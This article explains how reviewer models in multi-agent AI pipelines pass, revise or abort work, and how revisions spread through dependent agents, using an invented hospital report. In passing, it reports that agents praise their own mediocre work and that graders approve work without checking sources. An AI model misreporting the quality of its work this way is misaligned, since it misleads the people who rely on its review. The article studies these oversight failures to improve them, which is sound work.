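# Reviewer models in AI agent pipelines: pass, revise and abort verdicts, re-runs, and output released without approval

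## Agents, dependency graphs and review loops

Many AI systems divide a large job among several language models. One model collects material, another analyses it, another writes up the result, and an ordinary program passes the files between them. Often another model reviews the finished piece and decides whether to pass it, send it back for revision or stop the job. The program acts on that verdict, usually without waiting for a person.

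An agent is a language model with a role, instructions and often some tools, such as web search or a place to run code, that produces one piece of the larger job. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, December 2024) uses "agent" more narrowly, for systems in which the model decides what to do next, and calls a system a "workflow" if code fixes the path in advance. By that definition most pipelines with a reviewer are workflows, though nearly everyone calls the models inside them agents.

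### Why split a job at all

The usual argument for using several agents is that a single model does long jobs badly. *PublicAgent* (Montazeri, Feng and Sha, 2025) describes a system that answers questions from public datasets, such as a journalist's question about how common high blood pressure is among American adults. Answering it requires defining "adult" and "high blood pressure", finding a suitable dataset, working out what each column holds, running the statistics, and writing up the answer with its limitations. The paper argues that if a single model does all this in one long session, its attention is spread over more and more text, the reasoning that suits searching interferes with the reasoning that suits statistics, and early mistakes carry into later steps unnoticed.

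The system uses four agents to clarify the question, find the data, analyse it and write the report. The researchers tested it with five models on 50 questions, removing agents to see what each contributed. The system failed outright in hundreds of instances without the data-finding or analysis agent, while removing the clarifying or report agent mostly just made the answers worse.

This is weaker evidence for splitting than it looks. Removing the step that finds the data breaks a data pipeline, which shows that the step matters, but not that a separate model should do it. Teams of agents do less well in comparisons that hold computation fixed. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave one model and several cooperating models the same budget of thinking tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). On questions that require chaining several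 facts together, the single model did as well or better. *PACE* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues of 260 tool-using configurations, in which the benefit of extra agents shrank as the underlying model got more competent, and became a loss past a threshold of about 45%.

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that several agents typically use three to ten times as many tokens as one agent on an equivalent task, because they duplicate context, send each other messages and summarise their results at every handoff. By October 2026, Anthropic was advising developers that using fewer subagents can improve quality as well as save money and time.

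Splitting a job is still useful when parts of it can proceed independently. For complex tasks of this kind, *Building Effective AI Agents*, Anthropic's white paper for businesses, reports a 90.2% advantage for multi-agent systems in the company's internal research. Separate steps also produce separate outputs, and a program or a person can check each one before the next step uses it. For review, that is probably the best reason to split, although many pipelines check only the last output.

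### A dependency graph with a hole in it

Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) gives the basic rule for ordering work among several agents, which is that a step has to wait for any step whose output it needs, and steps that don't need each other can run at the same time. A dependency graph shows this with an arrow from each agent to every agent that uses its output. An agent is upstream of all the agents that use its output, directly or through others, and they are downstream of it.

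*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) cites truth-maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle described in 1979, as an early way of keeping such a record. These programs stored the justification for each belief, so that when an assumption changed they could find the beliefs that depended on it.

Consider an invented case. A hospital has a file on 1,000 patients and wants a report on them, and a pipeline of five agents produces it:

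| Agent | Uses | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Loader | The hospital's file | A raw table of patients |
| Cleaner | The loader's raw table | A tidy table, with errors and duplicates removed |
| Statistics agent | The cleaner's tidy table | Averages and comparisons |
| Chart agent | The cleaner's tidy table | Charts |
| Report writer | The statistics and the charts | The report |

The statistics agent and the chart agent can run in parallel because neither depends on the other. Both depend on the cleaner. The report writer also depends on the cleaner, but only indirectly, since it never uses the cleaner's table. A reviewer then reads the report.

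Suppose the cleaner deletes 100 of the 1,000 patients because their rows had a blank in some column, and leaves no note. Nothing crashes. The statistics agent computes correct averages for the remaining 900, the chart agent draws the same 900, and the report writer finds that the numbers and charts agree, because both came from one table. The damage is slight if the missing patients resembled the rest, but if they had blanks because they were too ill to take a test, the report makes the hospital's patients look healthier than they are.

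No agent further down can recover those patients from what it receives. This follows from the data processing inequality in information theory. If Y depends on X, and Z depends on X only through Y, then Z cannot carry more information about X than Y does, or in symbols I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). In the hospital's pipeline, X is the raw table, Y the tidy one and Z the report. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* uses the inequality to argue that every handoff between agents can lose information. A reviewer with only the report has the same limitation. It could flag a possible omission if it had the hospital's total of 1,000 patients from another source.

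Real pipelines look much like this one. *A2P-Vis* (Gan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that profiles a raw dataset, writes and runs plotting code, and turns the charts into a written report. One check filters out figures that are hard to read, and another scores candidate findings for qualities such as correctness, depth and specificity. These checks are useful, but a clear chart of 900 patients would pass the readability filter even if the data behind it were wrong.

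### From self-feedback to separate graders

In the simplest review loop, one model writes a draft, a second model evaluates it, and the first model uses the evaluation to try again.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), an influential early review loop, used a single model to write a draft, comment on it, and rewrite it in light of the comments, with a separate prompt for each step. The rewriting prompt included all the earlier drafts and comments so that the model could avoid repeating its mistakes, and the loop ran for at most four rounds. Across seven tasks, with the GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 models of the time, the loop improved results by about 20 percentage points on average.

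The content of the comments mattered a good deal. In one task, ChatGPT had to rewrite a text to reverse its sentiment. It scored 43.2 with specific comments, 31.2 with generic ones, and zero when it revised without any.

Mathematics was the exception. On word problems, GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5's did not change. Madaan and colleagues traced this to the commenting step, because a chain of reasoning can look consistent and still contain one wrong operation. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gains rose above 5%. So the models could fix at least some of their errors once they knew an answer was wrong, but they had trouble finding those errors themselves. Those models are long out of date, but researchers still distinguish between fixing a flaw and noticing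 it.

*Building effective agents* named the two-role version "evaluator-optimizer" in December 2024. Anthropic recommended it when a person's feedback would demonstrably improve the draft and a model can supply that kind of feedback. Mathematics in 2023 met the first condition but not the second. Anthropic published sample code the same day as *Evaluator optimizer* (2024). One function prompts a model for a solution, and another prompts a model to evaluate it and return a label with comments. If the label is "PASS", the program returns the solution. Otherwise it sends the previous attempts and the latest comments back to the generator and repeats the process, with no limit on the number of rounds.

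In the sample run, the task is to write a small piece of code that stores and retrieves numbers. The evaluator finds the core algorithm correct but withholds its pass and asks for better error handling, type hints and documentation, which the next version adds. The evaluator's instructions allow a pass only when it has no further suggestions, so the loop might run for many rounds. Most developers cap the number of rounds. In *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, Shrivastava (2026) calls the loop between a writer and a critic a standard pattern and observes that a fixed maximum number of rounds almost always ends it.

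An engineer at Anthropic, writing in March 2026 about systems that build whole applications over several hours, found that agents confidently praise their own work even when a person can see it is mediocre. A separate evaluator is also lenient, since it too is a language model judging a language model's output, but the engineer found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a writer critical of its own work. In one comparison, a single agent built a video game maker whose games did not respond to the player's input. A system with a planner, a builder and an evaluator built one that worked, at more than 20 times the cost. The evaluator was not the only reason for the improvement, because the planner had also written a far more ambitious specification. When a stronger model came out, the engineer found that the evaluator was unnecessary overhead on tasks the builder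 could now do reliably alone, but still caught real gaps on harder ones.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents* offered this loop as a research preview to developers who requested access. In May, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced that the feature, called "outcomes", was in public beta, and reported that it had raised task success by up to 10 points over a standard prompting loop in the company's own tests. The developer writes a rubric, a list of criteria for the finished work. According to *Define outcomes*, Anthropic's documentation for the feature, the platform sets up a grader with its own context window (the text a model can see while it works), so that the agent's choices during the task do not influence the grader. The loop allows three rounds by default, and the developer can raise the limit to as many as 20.

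*Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), a tutorial from the same company, shows one run from start to finish. A writer agent must produce a brief on the economics of fast chargers for electric cars, covering seven topics with verified quotations. The grader, which has the same model and tools as the writer, rejects the first draft because the draft gives no figure for one kind of electricity charge and cites a news article for a company's losses. The second draft cites a press release that the company had filed with the US securities regulator, and the grader rejects that too because the rubric requires the annual or quarterly report. The third draft passes about 13 minutes after the run starts.

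Both rejections depended on how precisely the rubric was worded. Nowicki and Bhat warn that graders fail by default by approving everything, and that a vague criterion lets a grader find a paragraph on the right subject and mark the criterion as met without opening any sources. The hospital's report would pass a check for whether it states the number of patients, since it states 900. Checking that number against the original file could expose the missing hundred, provided that somebody thought to include this check in the rubric and the reviewer can open the file.

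If the reviewer finds the gap, a loop of two models sends the comments back to the model that wrote the draft. In the hospital's pipeline that is the report writer, which was never given the raw table and can at best add a sentence admitting that patients are missing. The repair has to start at the cleaner, and then the statistics, charts and report must be redone. The program also needs a rule for when to give up. The verdict may also be wrong, because a reviewer given only a clear and consistent report on 900 patients has little reason to reject it.

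## What pass, revise and abort mean

A reviewer's reply has no effect until the surrounding program acts on it, so the three verdicts are most clearly defined by what the program does next. After a pass, it accepts the version the reviewer saw and lets the job continue or finish. After a revise, it sends the work back with the reviewer's comments, reruns one or more agents and runs another review. After an abort, it ends the job without using the work, because the reviewer has judged that revision is unlikely to help.

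AgentEnsemble's *Phase-Level Review and Retry* describes a similar design. AgentEnsemble is a framework for building pipelines out of phases, each with its own tasks and an optional reviewer. The reviewer replies with APPROVE, RETRY with feedback, or REJECT with a reason, and it can also send an earlier phase back. The framework withholds a phase's output from later phases until the reviewer approves it or the retries run out. After a REJECT, the later phases never run. The reviewer can be a model, a person at a console, or ordinary code. One sample in AgentEnsemble's *Phase Review and Retry* asks for a retry whenever a text has fewer than 500 characters, and the framework acts on that verdict as it would on a model's.

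The labels are a poor guide to what a verdict does. REJECT means abort in AgentEnsemble, but people also say that a reviewer "rejected" a draft when it only asked for changes. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that reviews scientific papers and then decides whether its own review is finished. Its "stop" verdict means the review is good enough to end there, so it is much closer to a pass than to an abort.

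### When a job ends for some other reason

A job can also end without anyone having judged the work. Claude Code, a coding agent, separates these cases fairly well. Its /goal command lets a user set a condition, such as every test in a folder passing, and the agent keeps working without further prompting. After each turn, a small, fast model reads the condition and the conversation and returns "Met", "Not yet met" or "Impossible", which correspond to pass, revise and abort. According to Anthropic's documentation, "Impossible" clears the goal and leaves a failed entry in the transcript with the model's reason.

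An authentication failure or an empty credit balance usually clears the goal too, but the user gets a warning with the cause and instructions to fix it and set the goal again. If the connection drops, the program keeps the goal and retries up to three times before pausing. The user can also clear the goal at any time.

Recording which of these happened is useful because the next step differs. A crashed job may well succeed on a second attempt, but an aborted one should fail again unless somebody changes the task or the inputs, assuming the reviewer was right. An interruption isn't evidence about the quality of the work, since the user may have just changed their mind. Crashes and aborts are easy to confuse in AgentEnsemble because its REJECT verdict throws an exception, which is how programs commonly signal a crash. A developer who retries after every exception would therefore restart jobs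 that the reviewer had just aborted.

AgentEnsemble's *phase review* example reserves rejection for output that is "fundamentally unusable", and another of its samples gives corrupted data as the reason for rejection. In the hospital's pipeline, an abort would be right if the original file had lost half its rows before the loader opened it, because no agent could restore them. If the cleaner had deleted 100 patients' records instead, they would still be in the hospital's file, and running the cleaner again could recover them.

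An explicit abort is also useful to the program that called the pipeline. *VReAct* (2026), which adds a layer of checks to a language-model agent, reports that without the checks, every run either produced an answer or hit the step limit, and none ended in a refusal. With the checks, every run ended in a decision with a recorded cause. The paper argues that this is what allows a component to be built into a larger system, regardless of any effect on accuracy. A caller that receives "the source file is incomplete" can ask for a new file, which it can't do if it gets only a fluent report or a timeout.

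A reviewer may also lack the evidence to judge. Suppose the hospital's reviewer has only the finished report and must say whether it covers every patient. It has no basis for a pass or an abort, and a revise verdict might send the writer looking for a fault that isn't there. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises developers to give a model grader a way out, such as an instruction to return "Unknown" when it has too little information.

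Zhang and colleagues' system can hold back a decision. It returns "continue" if another round of searching has something definite to look for, and "defer" if missing material or a need for expert judgment prevents a responsible decision. On 271 papers it had not seen before, it returned "stop" for 142. A separate search by other models found that the review had missed or left open a major problem in 8 of those, or 5.6%. The researchers put the upper bound on that rate at 9.9%, compared with 16.4% if the system had stopped on every paper. The option to hold back therefore made the remaining decisions safer, but it left almost half the papers without one.

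Some products use one verdict for both this case and abort. Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)* describes a similar loop for an agent called Hermes, in which "blocked" covers goals that are impossible, out of scope, or in need of something from the user. Hermes only pauses and shows the reason, so the user can supply what is missing, change the goal or tell the agent to carry on. Combining these cases would be a bad choice if "blocked" ended the job.

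### The results in Anthropic's outcomes feature

In the outcomes feature, a grader checks an agent's work against a rubric, and the result of each review determines what happens next. This section covers four of these results. A fifth marks the end of the allowed rounds.

| Result | When it occurs | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| satisfied | The work meets the rubric | The session goes idle |
| needs_revision | The grader finds gaps | The agent starts another round, with the grader's explanation |
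| failed | The rubric does not apply to the deliverables | The session goes idle |
| interrupted | The user interrupts, perhaps before any grading has begun | Work on this outcome pauses, and the user can start a new one |

Anthropic uses "failed" for a mismatch between the rubric and what the agent was supposed to deliver, not for bad work. Nowicki and Bhat give the example of a task that asks for the text in the agent's reply and a rubric that grades a file. This is an abort in the sense that more rounds would be pointless, since the writer can't fix the mismatch by writing better. The fault lies with whoever wrote the instructions. Anthropic's list of results has none for a brief too bad to be worth revising, so such a brief presumably keeps getting needs_revision until the rounds run out.

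The session goes idle whether the result is `satisfied` or `failed`, and the agent has already written its files to the output folder by the time the grader looks at them. A program that waits for the session to go idle and then downloads the files therefore also has to read the result to check for a pass. The tutorial's display code is slightly misleading because it prints "needs_revision" above the feedback for every result except `satisfied`, and shows the true result only in its last line.

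In the tutorial's run on the economics of fast chargers, the reviewer returned `needs_revision` twice, over a missing figure and the source for a company's losses, and then returned `satisfied`. The first draft met five of the seven coverage requirements. Its citations also looked fine, since all six pages loaded and every quotation matched its page and supported its claim.

The second draft met six. It cited a press release for the net loss of EVgo, a charging company. The release was on the securities regulator's website and the quotation was accurate, but the rubric explicitly ruled out press releases. The writer's task had asked only for "named-operator economics", so without that line in the rubric the loop would have ended one round earlier with the weaker source.

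Even the final pass, for a draft that cited EVgo's annual report, was a bit lenient. The rubric required the grader to check that each quoted passage backs the claim it accompanies. For EVgo's loss of $126.7 million, the final brief quotes only the heading of the income statement, which gives the dates and units but not the loss. The linked page may well show the right number, but on a strict reading the grader should have sent the quotation back for one more correction. Instead, it reported that all six quotations supported their claims.

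Graders tend to approve everything, so Nowicki and Bhat advise making the grader produce evidence before it can return satisfied, such as a page it has fetched or a formula it has traced. They also suggest telling the grader what to ignore, because otherwise it wastes rounds on style. Each round gets a fresh grader that rechecks the whole brief, so a later grader can catch what an earlier one missed, but it can also object to a passage the earlier one accepted.

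### Choosing the cheapest verdict

Nowicki and Bhat note that a grader that is too strict causes an extra round, while one that is too lenient ends the loop with the bad version still in place. How suspicious a reviewer should be before withholding a pass depends on how bad each outcome would be.

Let p be the probability that the work is flawed, and L the loss if flawed work goes out. A revision costs c, including the extra review, and leaves a probability p′ that the work is still flawed. An abort costs A, for the work thrown away and the result that nobody gets. The expected costs are then:

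- Pass: pL
- Revise: c + min(p′L, A)
- Abort: A

The "min" is there because the program faces a choice again after the revision. It can release the new version, at an expected cost of p′L, or abort after all, at a cost of A, and the formula assumes that it takes the cheaper option. With L = 100, A = 20 and c = 2, three cases come out differently:

| p | p′ | Pass | Revise | Abort | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
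| 0.30 | 0.10 | 30 | 12 | 20 | Revise |
| 0.30 | 0.28 | 30 | 22 | 20 | Abort |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 5 | 6 | 20 | Pass |

The work in the first two rows is equally likely to be flawed, but the verdicts differ because revision is more likely to fix it in one case than in the other. The last row also depends on what revision would achieve: passing is the better choice only because revision would reduce the risk so little. If revision cut the risk from 5% to 1%, the expected loss would be 3 for revising and 5 for passing, so the reviewer should send the work back even though it is probably fine.

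With these costs, passing is better than aborting if p is below A/L, or 20%. Revising is better than aborting if p′ is below (A − c)/L, or 18%. If the revised work would be worth releasing, revising is better than passing when it lowers the risk by more than c/L, or two percentage points. If revision tends to make the work worse, so that p′ is higher than p, revising is never the best choice.

In the hospital's pipeline, p′ depends on which agent gets the work back. Suppose the reviewer suspects that patients are missing. The report writer can't restore them, so sending the report back resembles the second row, and by this rule the reviewer should abort the job. Sending the job back to the cleaner might resemble the first row. This raises c above 2, because the statistics, charts and report must also be redone, but with p′ at 0.10, revising is still the best choice for any c below 10.

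The rule undervalues revision because it assumes that the second review adds no information, so the program must treat all revised work alike. In the second row, 28% of revised work is still flawed. Suppose the second review can sort that work into a good group, with 70% of the cases and a 4% risk of flaws, and a bad group, with the other 30% and an 84% risk. (The average is still 28%.) The program would release the good group and abort the bad one. The expected loss from revising is then 2 + 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 20 = 10.8, compared with 20 for an immediate abort. Revising is therefore worthwhile more often if the reviewer can tell good revisions from bad ones, but not if it passes nearly everything.

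Many systems use fixed cut-offs instead. *PROTEA* (2026), a tool that helps developers improve multi-agent workflows, has a model score each agent's output between 0 and 1. By default, it displays PASS at 0.8 or above, WARN from 0.55 up to 0.8, and FAIL below 0.55, but developers can change these thresholds. A fixed default is reasonable for showing developers where to look, but harder to defend for releasing work automatically. Nobody should assume that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the work is sound. Even if it did, passing and aborting would break even at that score only if releasing flawed work were five times as bad as aborting. If it were fifty times as bad, the work would need a 98% chance of being sound.

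The least reliable part of the calculation is p, because a reviewer that writes "90% confident" has not measured anything. A developer can estimate p better by checking how often work with a given verdict later turned out to be flawed.

### When the program cannot read the verdict

All this depends on the program being able to read the reviewer's verdict, and sometimes it can't. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), which measures how often model judges change their verdicts, about 24% of one judge's replies had no readable verdict. The judge put its verdict at the end, so replies that ran over the length limit were cut off before it. The other judge had almost no such failures. After the study switched to output that had to follow a fixed schema, at least 99.8% of each judge's verdicts were valid.

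If AgentEnsemble doesn't recognise a reviewer's reply, it treats the reply as APPROVE. Its design document calls this a "safe default". If a reviewer writes that the report leaves out 100 patients but doesn't start the reply with RETRY, the report passes.

Approving work when the reviewer's reply is unreadable makes the most sense when flawed work is rare, which is also when review is least needed. A formatting mistake in the reply isn't evidence about the work, and it seems perverse to throw away hours of sound analysis over a missing keyword. An unreadable reply leaves p roughly where it was before the review. If only 5% of work is flawed, approving has an expected loss of 5 and aborting a loss of 20, so the decision rule favors approving. At 30%, the expected loss from approving rises to 30, and the rule favors aborting.

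Treating an unreadable reply as an approval also pushes every error in the same direction. It does no harm if the reviewer meant to approve, but otherwise it lets flawed work through looking as if someone had checked it.

That second problem led trusty-review's developers to change its design. The program has a model review proposed code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share and merge code. Its original specification approved a change if the model's reply was unreadable, so that a fault in the reviewer would never hold up a merge. Notes in the source code now call this a safety hole, because it put a green check mark on a review that had never happened. The current version returns UNKNOWN, which can't count as approval.

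In many systems nobody would notice the difference. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places in 40 popular open-source agent systems where a program calls a model and acts on the reply. Of the models' outputs, 48% either decide what the program does next or run as code, and 73% of those never reach a person. The program checked something both before and after the call at 82% of the places, but only 5.3% met every requirement the researchers had derived for them. Knowing that a program has some check on a verdict is therefore little reassurance that it has the right one.

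The opposite default is to abort on any unreadable reply. With the judge that failed 24% of the time, this would abort about a quarter of all jobs over formatting, including sound ones. Hermes instead counts a malformed reply as "continue", so the agent keeps working. Nous Research calls this failing open, but it is the cautious choice for release because the goal stays unfinished. If the judge stays broken, however, the agent keeps working on a task it may have finished long ago, until it uses up its budget of 20 turns.

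It is usually better to leave the work alone and ask the reviewer again, since the fault is in the review. But repeating the identical request may not be enough. In the pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable*, most items had at least nine readable verdicts out of ten, so the remaining items must have failed much more often than the average of 24%. A higher length limit or a fixed schema addresses the cause. If the second attempt also fails, the pipeline should mark the verdict as unknown and hold the job for a person. If no person is available, the developer has to decide based on the costs L and A, and should at least label the output as unreviewed if they choose approval.

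Unreadable replies may be more common when the work under review has many faults. A reviewer that finds many faults has more to write, so it is more likely to hit a length limit before it gives a verdict. This is a guess. *Pinned and Still Unstable* found no identifiable group of prompts where the failures clustered, although its judges were choosing between two answers rather than listing faults.

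In research that only needs an average, the choice of default for unreadable verdicts may hardly matter. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected 52,500 judgments from seven models, of which 94.2% were readable. The smallest model's output was unreadable 23% of the time. Switching between counting unreadable judgments as positive, counting them as negative and leaving them out changed the total error rate by less than two percentage points for five of the models, and by about six at most. A small effect on the average doesn't make the choice safe in a pipeline, where each verdict decides a particular job. *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of how much judges depend on the wording of their instructions, follows a rule that would also be good for pipelines. It keeps verdicts, refusals and malformed replies as separate categories and never rounds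 a malformed reply to the nearest label.

A misread verdict can do more damage than an unreadable one, because it doesn't trigger a fallback. In an early run for *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the program searched each of the judge's replies for CORRECT before it searched for INCORRECT. The second word contains the first, so the program counted every INCORRECT as CORRECT. The researchers noticed only because the totals were implausible for a very small model on a general-knowledge quiz: 190 correct answers, 10 retractions and no incorrect answers.

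trusty-review still has a gap of this kind, despite its stricter default. If it can't find a properly structured verdict, it searches the end of the reply for keywords, with the severest first. A reply that ended "do not APPROVE", with none of the severer keywords nearby, would count as an approval.

A fixed schema prevents most of these accidents, but it guarantees only the format of the reply. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that judges sometimes returned correctly formatted but empty output. A program should therefore require a verdict and a reason, and treat an empty reply like an unreadable one.

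The program may also read a verdict correctly but be unable to carry it out. A reviewer in AgentEnsemble can ask for an earlier phase to run again, but only the one directly before its own. If it names any other phase, the framework logs a warning and treats the verdict as APPROVE. Suppose the hospital had built its pipeline in AgentEnsemble, with each agent as a phase. If the reviewer of the final report had correctly traced the missing patients to the cleaner and asked for the cleaner to run again, the framework would have treated that request as approval of the report.

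## How a revise verdict spreads through dependent agents

Suppose the reviewer of the hospital's report notices the 100 missing patients and returns a revise verdict. The reviewer or the program first has to work out which agent's output was wrong. That agent runs again with the reviewer's feedback, and the program marks every output that relied on the agent's old table as stale. The program then re-runs the agents that made those outputs, each after the agents it depends on, in a chain of re-runs called a revision cascade. The reviewer then reads the new report.

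On a retry, AgentEnsemble adds the reviewer's comments and the agent's previous output to the prompt, before the original task. Passing on feedback this way is easy, and most of the difficulty is in deciding which agents should get the comments and what else has to run again.

### Finding the agent at fault

A failure often shows up long after the mistake that caused it. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes the step where a bad outcome becomes visible from the decisive step. A step is decisive if correcting it, and letting the rest of the run unfold from there, would have prevented the failure. The hospital's failure becomes visible in the report, but the decisive step is the cleaner's. More than one step in a run can pass this test.

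Language models are mediocre at finding the step that caused a failure. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models the transcripts of failed jobs and asked which step was responsible. On transcripts averaging nine steps, Opus 5 was best at picking a step by the right agent (67%), and GPT-5.6 Terra was best at picking the exact step (52%). On transcripts averaging 29 steps, Opus 5 found the right agent 82% of the time, but no model found the exact step more than 39% of the time. The percentages for the longer transcripts fit a sample of only 28, so differences between models there mean little. Each agent in the hospital's pipeline acts only once, so finding the right agent is enough, and the agent scores are the better guide.

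Part of the difficulty may be eliciting the answer from the model. Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of seven small open models, and these usually found the faulty step more often than the models did when asked. For the largest Qwen model they tested, the classifier scored 48% on the shorter transcripts, while the best prompting method scored 14%. This approach only helps developers with access to a model's activations and labelled failures to train on.

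A reviewer also needs to see enough of the job to find where it went wrong. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, along with everything each agent had received. With the full record, a model identified the agent at fault in 66% of cases and the step where the run went wrong in 30%. With only the agents' outputs, it identified them in 54% and 17%. Letting the model re-run the system from suspect steps raised its score for the exact step to 33%. In these tests the model also had the correct answer to the task, which a reviewer normally lacks. Without that answer, its scores with the full record were 59% for the agent and 26% for the step.

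Chen and colleagues attribute a failure to a verifier if it was supposed to catch an upstream mistake and missed it. That is reasonable for deciding which part of a system to improve. But a program repairing a job has to go back to the agent that made the mistake, because running the verifier again doesn't correct that agent's output.

### Which outputs go stale

Once the program knows where to start, it needs to know how much finished work it can keep. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* gives a rule with a short proof. The rule treats a job as a graph without loops, made up of sources, such as the hospital's file, and outputs. Each output has a local check, which looks only at that output and the inputs it uses directly. Let C be the set of sources that have changed, and D the set of outputs that were already failing their checks. The outputs open to revision are then

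S = Desc*(C ∪ D) ∩ outputs

where Desc* means the set itself plus everything downstream of it. If a revision changes nothing outside S, every output outside S still passes its check. If every output inside S passes after the revision as well, the whole job is consistent.

Any output outside S passed its check before, since otherwise it would be in D and therefore in S. Its content hasn't changed. Its inputs haven't changed either, because a changed input would be in C or S, and any output that uses such an input is downstream of C ∪ D and therefore in S. The check therefore runs on the same content and inputs as before and gives the same result.

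In the hospital's pipeline, C is empty because nobody has changed the original file. D contains only the tidy table. The statistics, charts and report all agree with that table, so they pass their local checks even though they are misleading. S consists of the tidy table, statistics, charts and report, and the loader's raw table is safe to keep. If the reviewer instead blames the report, S shrinks to the report alone. The guarantee then no longer holds, because the proof only applies if D includes every failing output.

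A program can do this marking without judging any content. Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, give each agent's run an identity,

k_v = h(σ_v, x_v, {k_u})

where h is a hash function, which turns data into a short fingerprint. Its ingredients are the agent's specification σ_v, its inputs x_v and the identities k_u of the runs directly upstream. Adding feedback to the cleaner's instructions changes the cleaner's identity, which in turn changes the identities of the statistics, the charts and the report. The loader's identity stays the same, so the program reuses its table. This method errs towards re-running. An identity depends on how the upstream agents ran and not on what they produced, so the downstream agents run again even if the cleaner returns exactly the same table.

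The next review has to follow the same order. If the cleaner's second table is still wrong and the statistics agent computes correct averages from it, a check on the statistics alone would pass them. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* compared rules for accepting such updates by replaying 130 revisions that one model had proposed. Accepting everything introduced new errors in 13 cases, and checking each item only against the inputs already in place did so in five. Accepting an item only if it and everything upstream of it had passed introduced none. A second model's 114 proposals introduced no new errors under any rule, so the strict rule only held back some correct updates there.

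### Counting the calls

If each agent makes one model call, the hospital's first run costs six calls, five for the agents and one for the reviewer. The cost of a revision depends on who gets the work back:

| Work goes back to | Agents that run again | Calls, including the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Report writer | Report writer | 2 |
| Chart agent | Chart agent, report writer | 3 |
| Statistics agent | Statistics agent, report writer | 3 |
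| Cleaner | Cleaner, statistics agent, chart agent, report writer | 5 |
| Loader | All five | 6 |

Sending the report back to its writer is the cheapest choice and leaves the flaw in place. Sending it to the cleaner costs five calls, so a first run plus two such revisions costs 6 + 5 + 5 = 16. Restarting the whole job both times would cost 18. (An agent with tools may make dozens of calls in one run, so these totals are only useful for comparison.)

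Because the difference between 16 and 18 is small, locating the fault may not be worthwhile. Suppose the reviewer correctly blames the cleaner with probability q and otherwise blames the report writer, and that the next review corrects any mistake. The expected number of calls is 5q + 7(1 − q), or 7 − 2q. A complete restart with the feedback takes six calls and needs no guess, so locating the fault saves calls only if q is above one half. If q is two thirds, about what Opus 5 achieved on the shorter transcripts, the average saving is a third of a call. Even that estimate is generous, because a reviewer that blames the wrong agent once may well do it again, and each wrong guess uses up one of the revisions the system allows. Locating the fault is much more useful in long pipelines where the fault is near the end.

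Restarting everything also reruns agents whose work was sound, which can change output that nobody complained about. *Incremental Consistency Execution for Autonomous Intelligent Systems* (2026) points out that most classical methods for updating a computation assume that the same input gives the same output, and that a program can tell whether two outputs are equal. Language models break the first assumption and make the second hard to use, since two reports can differ in every sentence and mean the same thing. In Rosen and Rosen's test with policy memos, when a change affected only an unrelated part of the job, the version with a dependency graph kept the final memo word for word in every run. The versions that worked in a loop rewrote it and often added unrelated material.

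An earlier review can shorten the cascade. In *AutoSwarm*, a framework by Li, Li and Huang (2026), an output becomes available to dependent agents only after a reviewer accepts it, and a change in the requirements cancels the acceptance. Suppose the hospital adds one reviewer after the cleaner. A first run then takes seven calls, but each correction to the table takes only two, because no downstream agent has started. Two corrections bring the total to 11 calls instead of 16. The extra reviewer lowers the total number of calls if it catches even one fault.

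### New statistics beside old charts

A reviewer in AgentEnsemble can send back only the phase directly before its own. In this "predecessor retry", the framework removes the earlier phase's output, re-runs that whole phase with the feedback, and then restarts the phase under review. AgentEnsemble's *Quality Gates on Agent Pipelines* gives the example of an ingestion phase followed by an analysis phase that uses the ingested data. In this example, nothing else depends on that data, so re-running the two phases replaces all the outdated output.

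AgentEnsemble's re-run does not reach every branch of the hospital's pipeline. Suppose each agent is a phase, and a reviewer checks the statistics against the hospital's own total. The reviewer finds that patients are missing and sends the work back to the cleaner, the statistics agent's direct predecessor. The cleaner returns a table of 1,000 patients, and the statistics agent computes new averages. AgentEnsemble does not re-run the chart agent, which had already finished. Even if the chart agent had still been drawing, it would have kept using the old table, because the framework copies the earlier outputs for each phase when that phase starts. The report writer therefore receives averages for 1,000 patients and charts of 900.

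The design document lists this as a known limitation. The mixed report is arguably worse than the original, which was at least internally consistent. A final reviewer might notice the mismatch if the charts show how many patients they cover, but it may not be visible if the charts show only percentages.

Grouping the agents differently avoids the problem. If the cleaner, the statistics agent and the chart agent form one phase and the report writer forms the next, a reviewer of the report can send the work back to the whole first phase. All three agents then run again, followed by the writer and the reviewer, which makes five calls, the same number as in the table. But the cleaner and the statistics agent would also re-run when only the charts are at fault.

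Another defence is a program that blocks the release of the mixed report. Acharya, Al Amin and Qin (2026), in *Structure Before Intelligence*, describe a control layer for scientific workflows that records the exact versions used to produce each output. If any of those versions has since been replaced, the program flags the output and everything downstream of it. Here, it would block the report until new charts replaced the old ones.

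Keeping such records lets a correction spread, but it can't show that a correction is needed. Acharya and colleagues tested their design on 60 cases from two workflows with planted faults. The design released 37 invalid results when it used fixed rules with no extra validation, and none when it validated every candidate.

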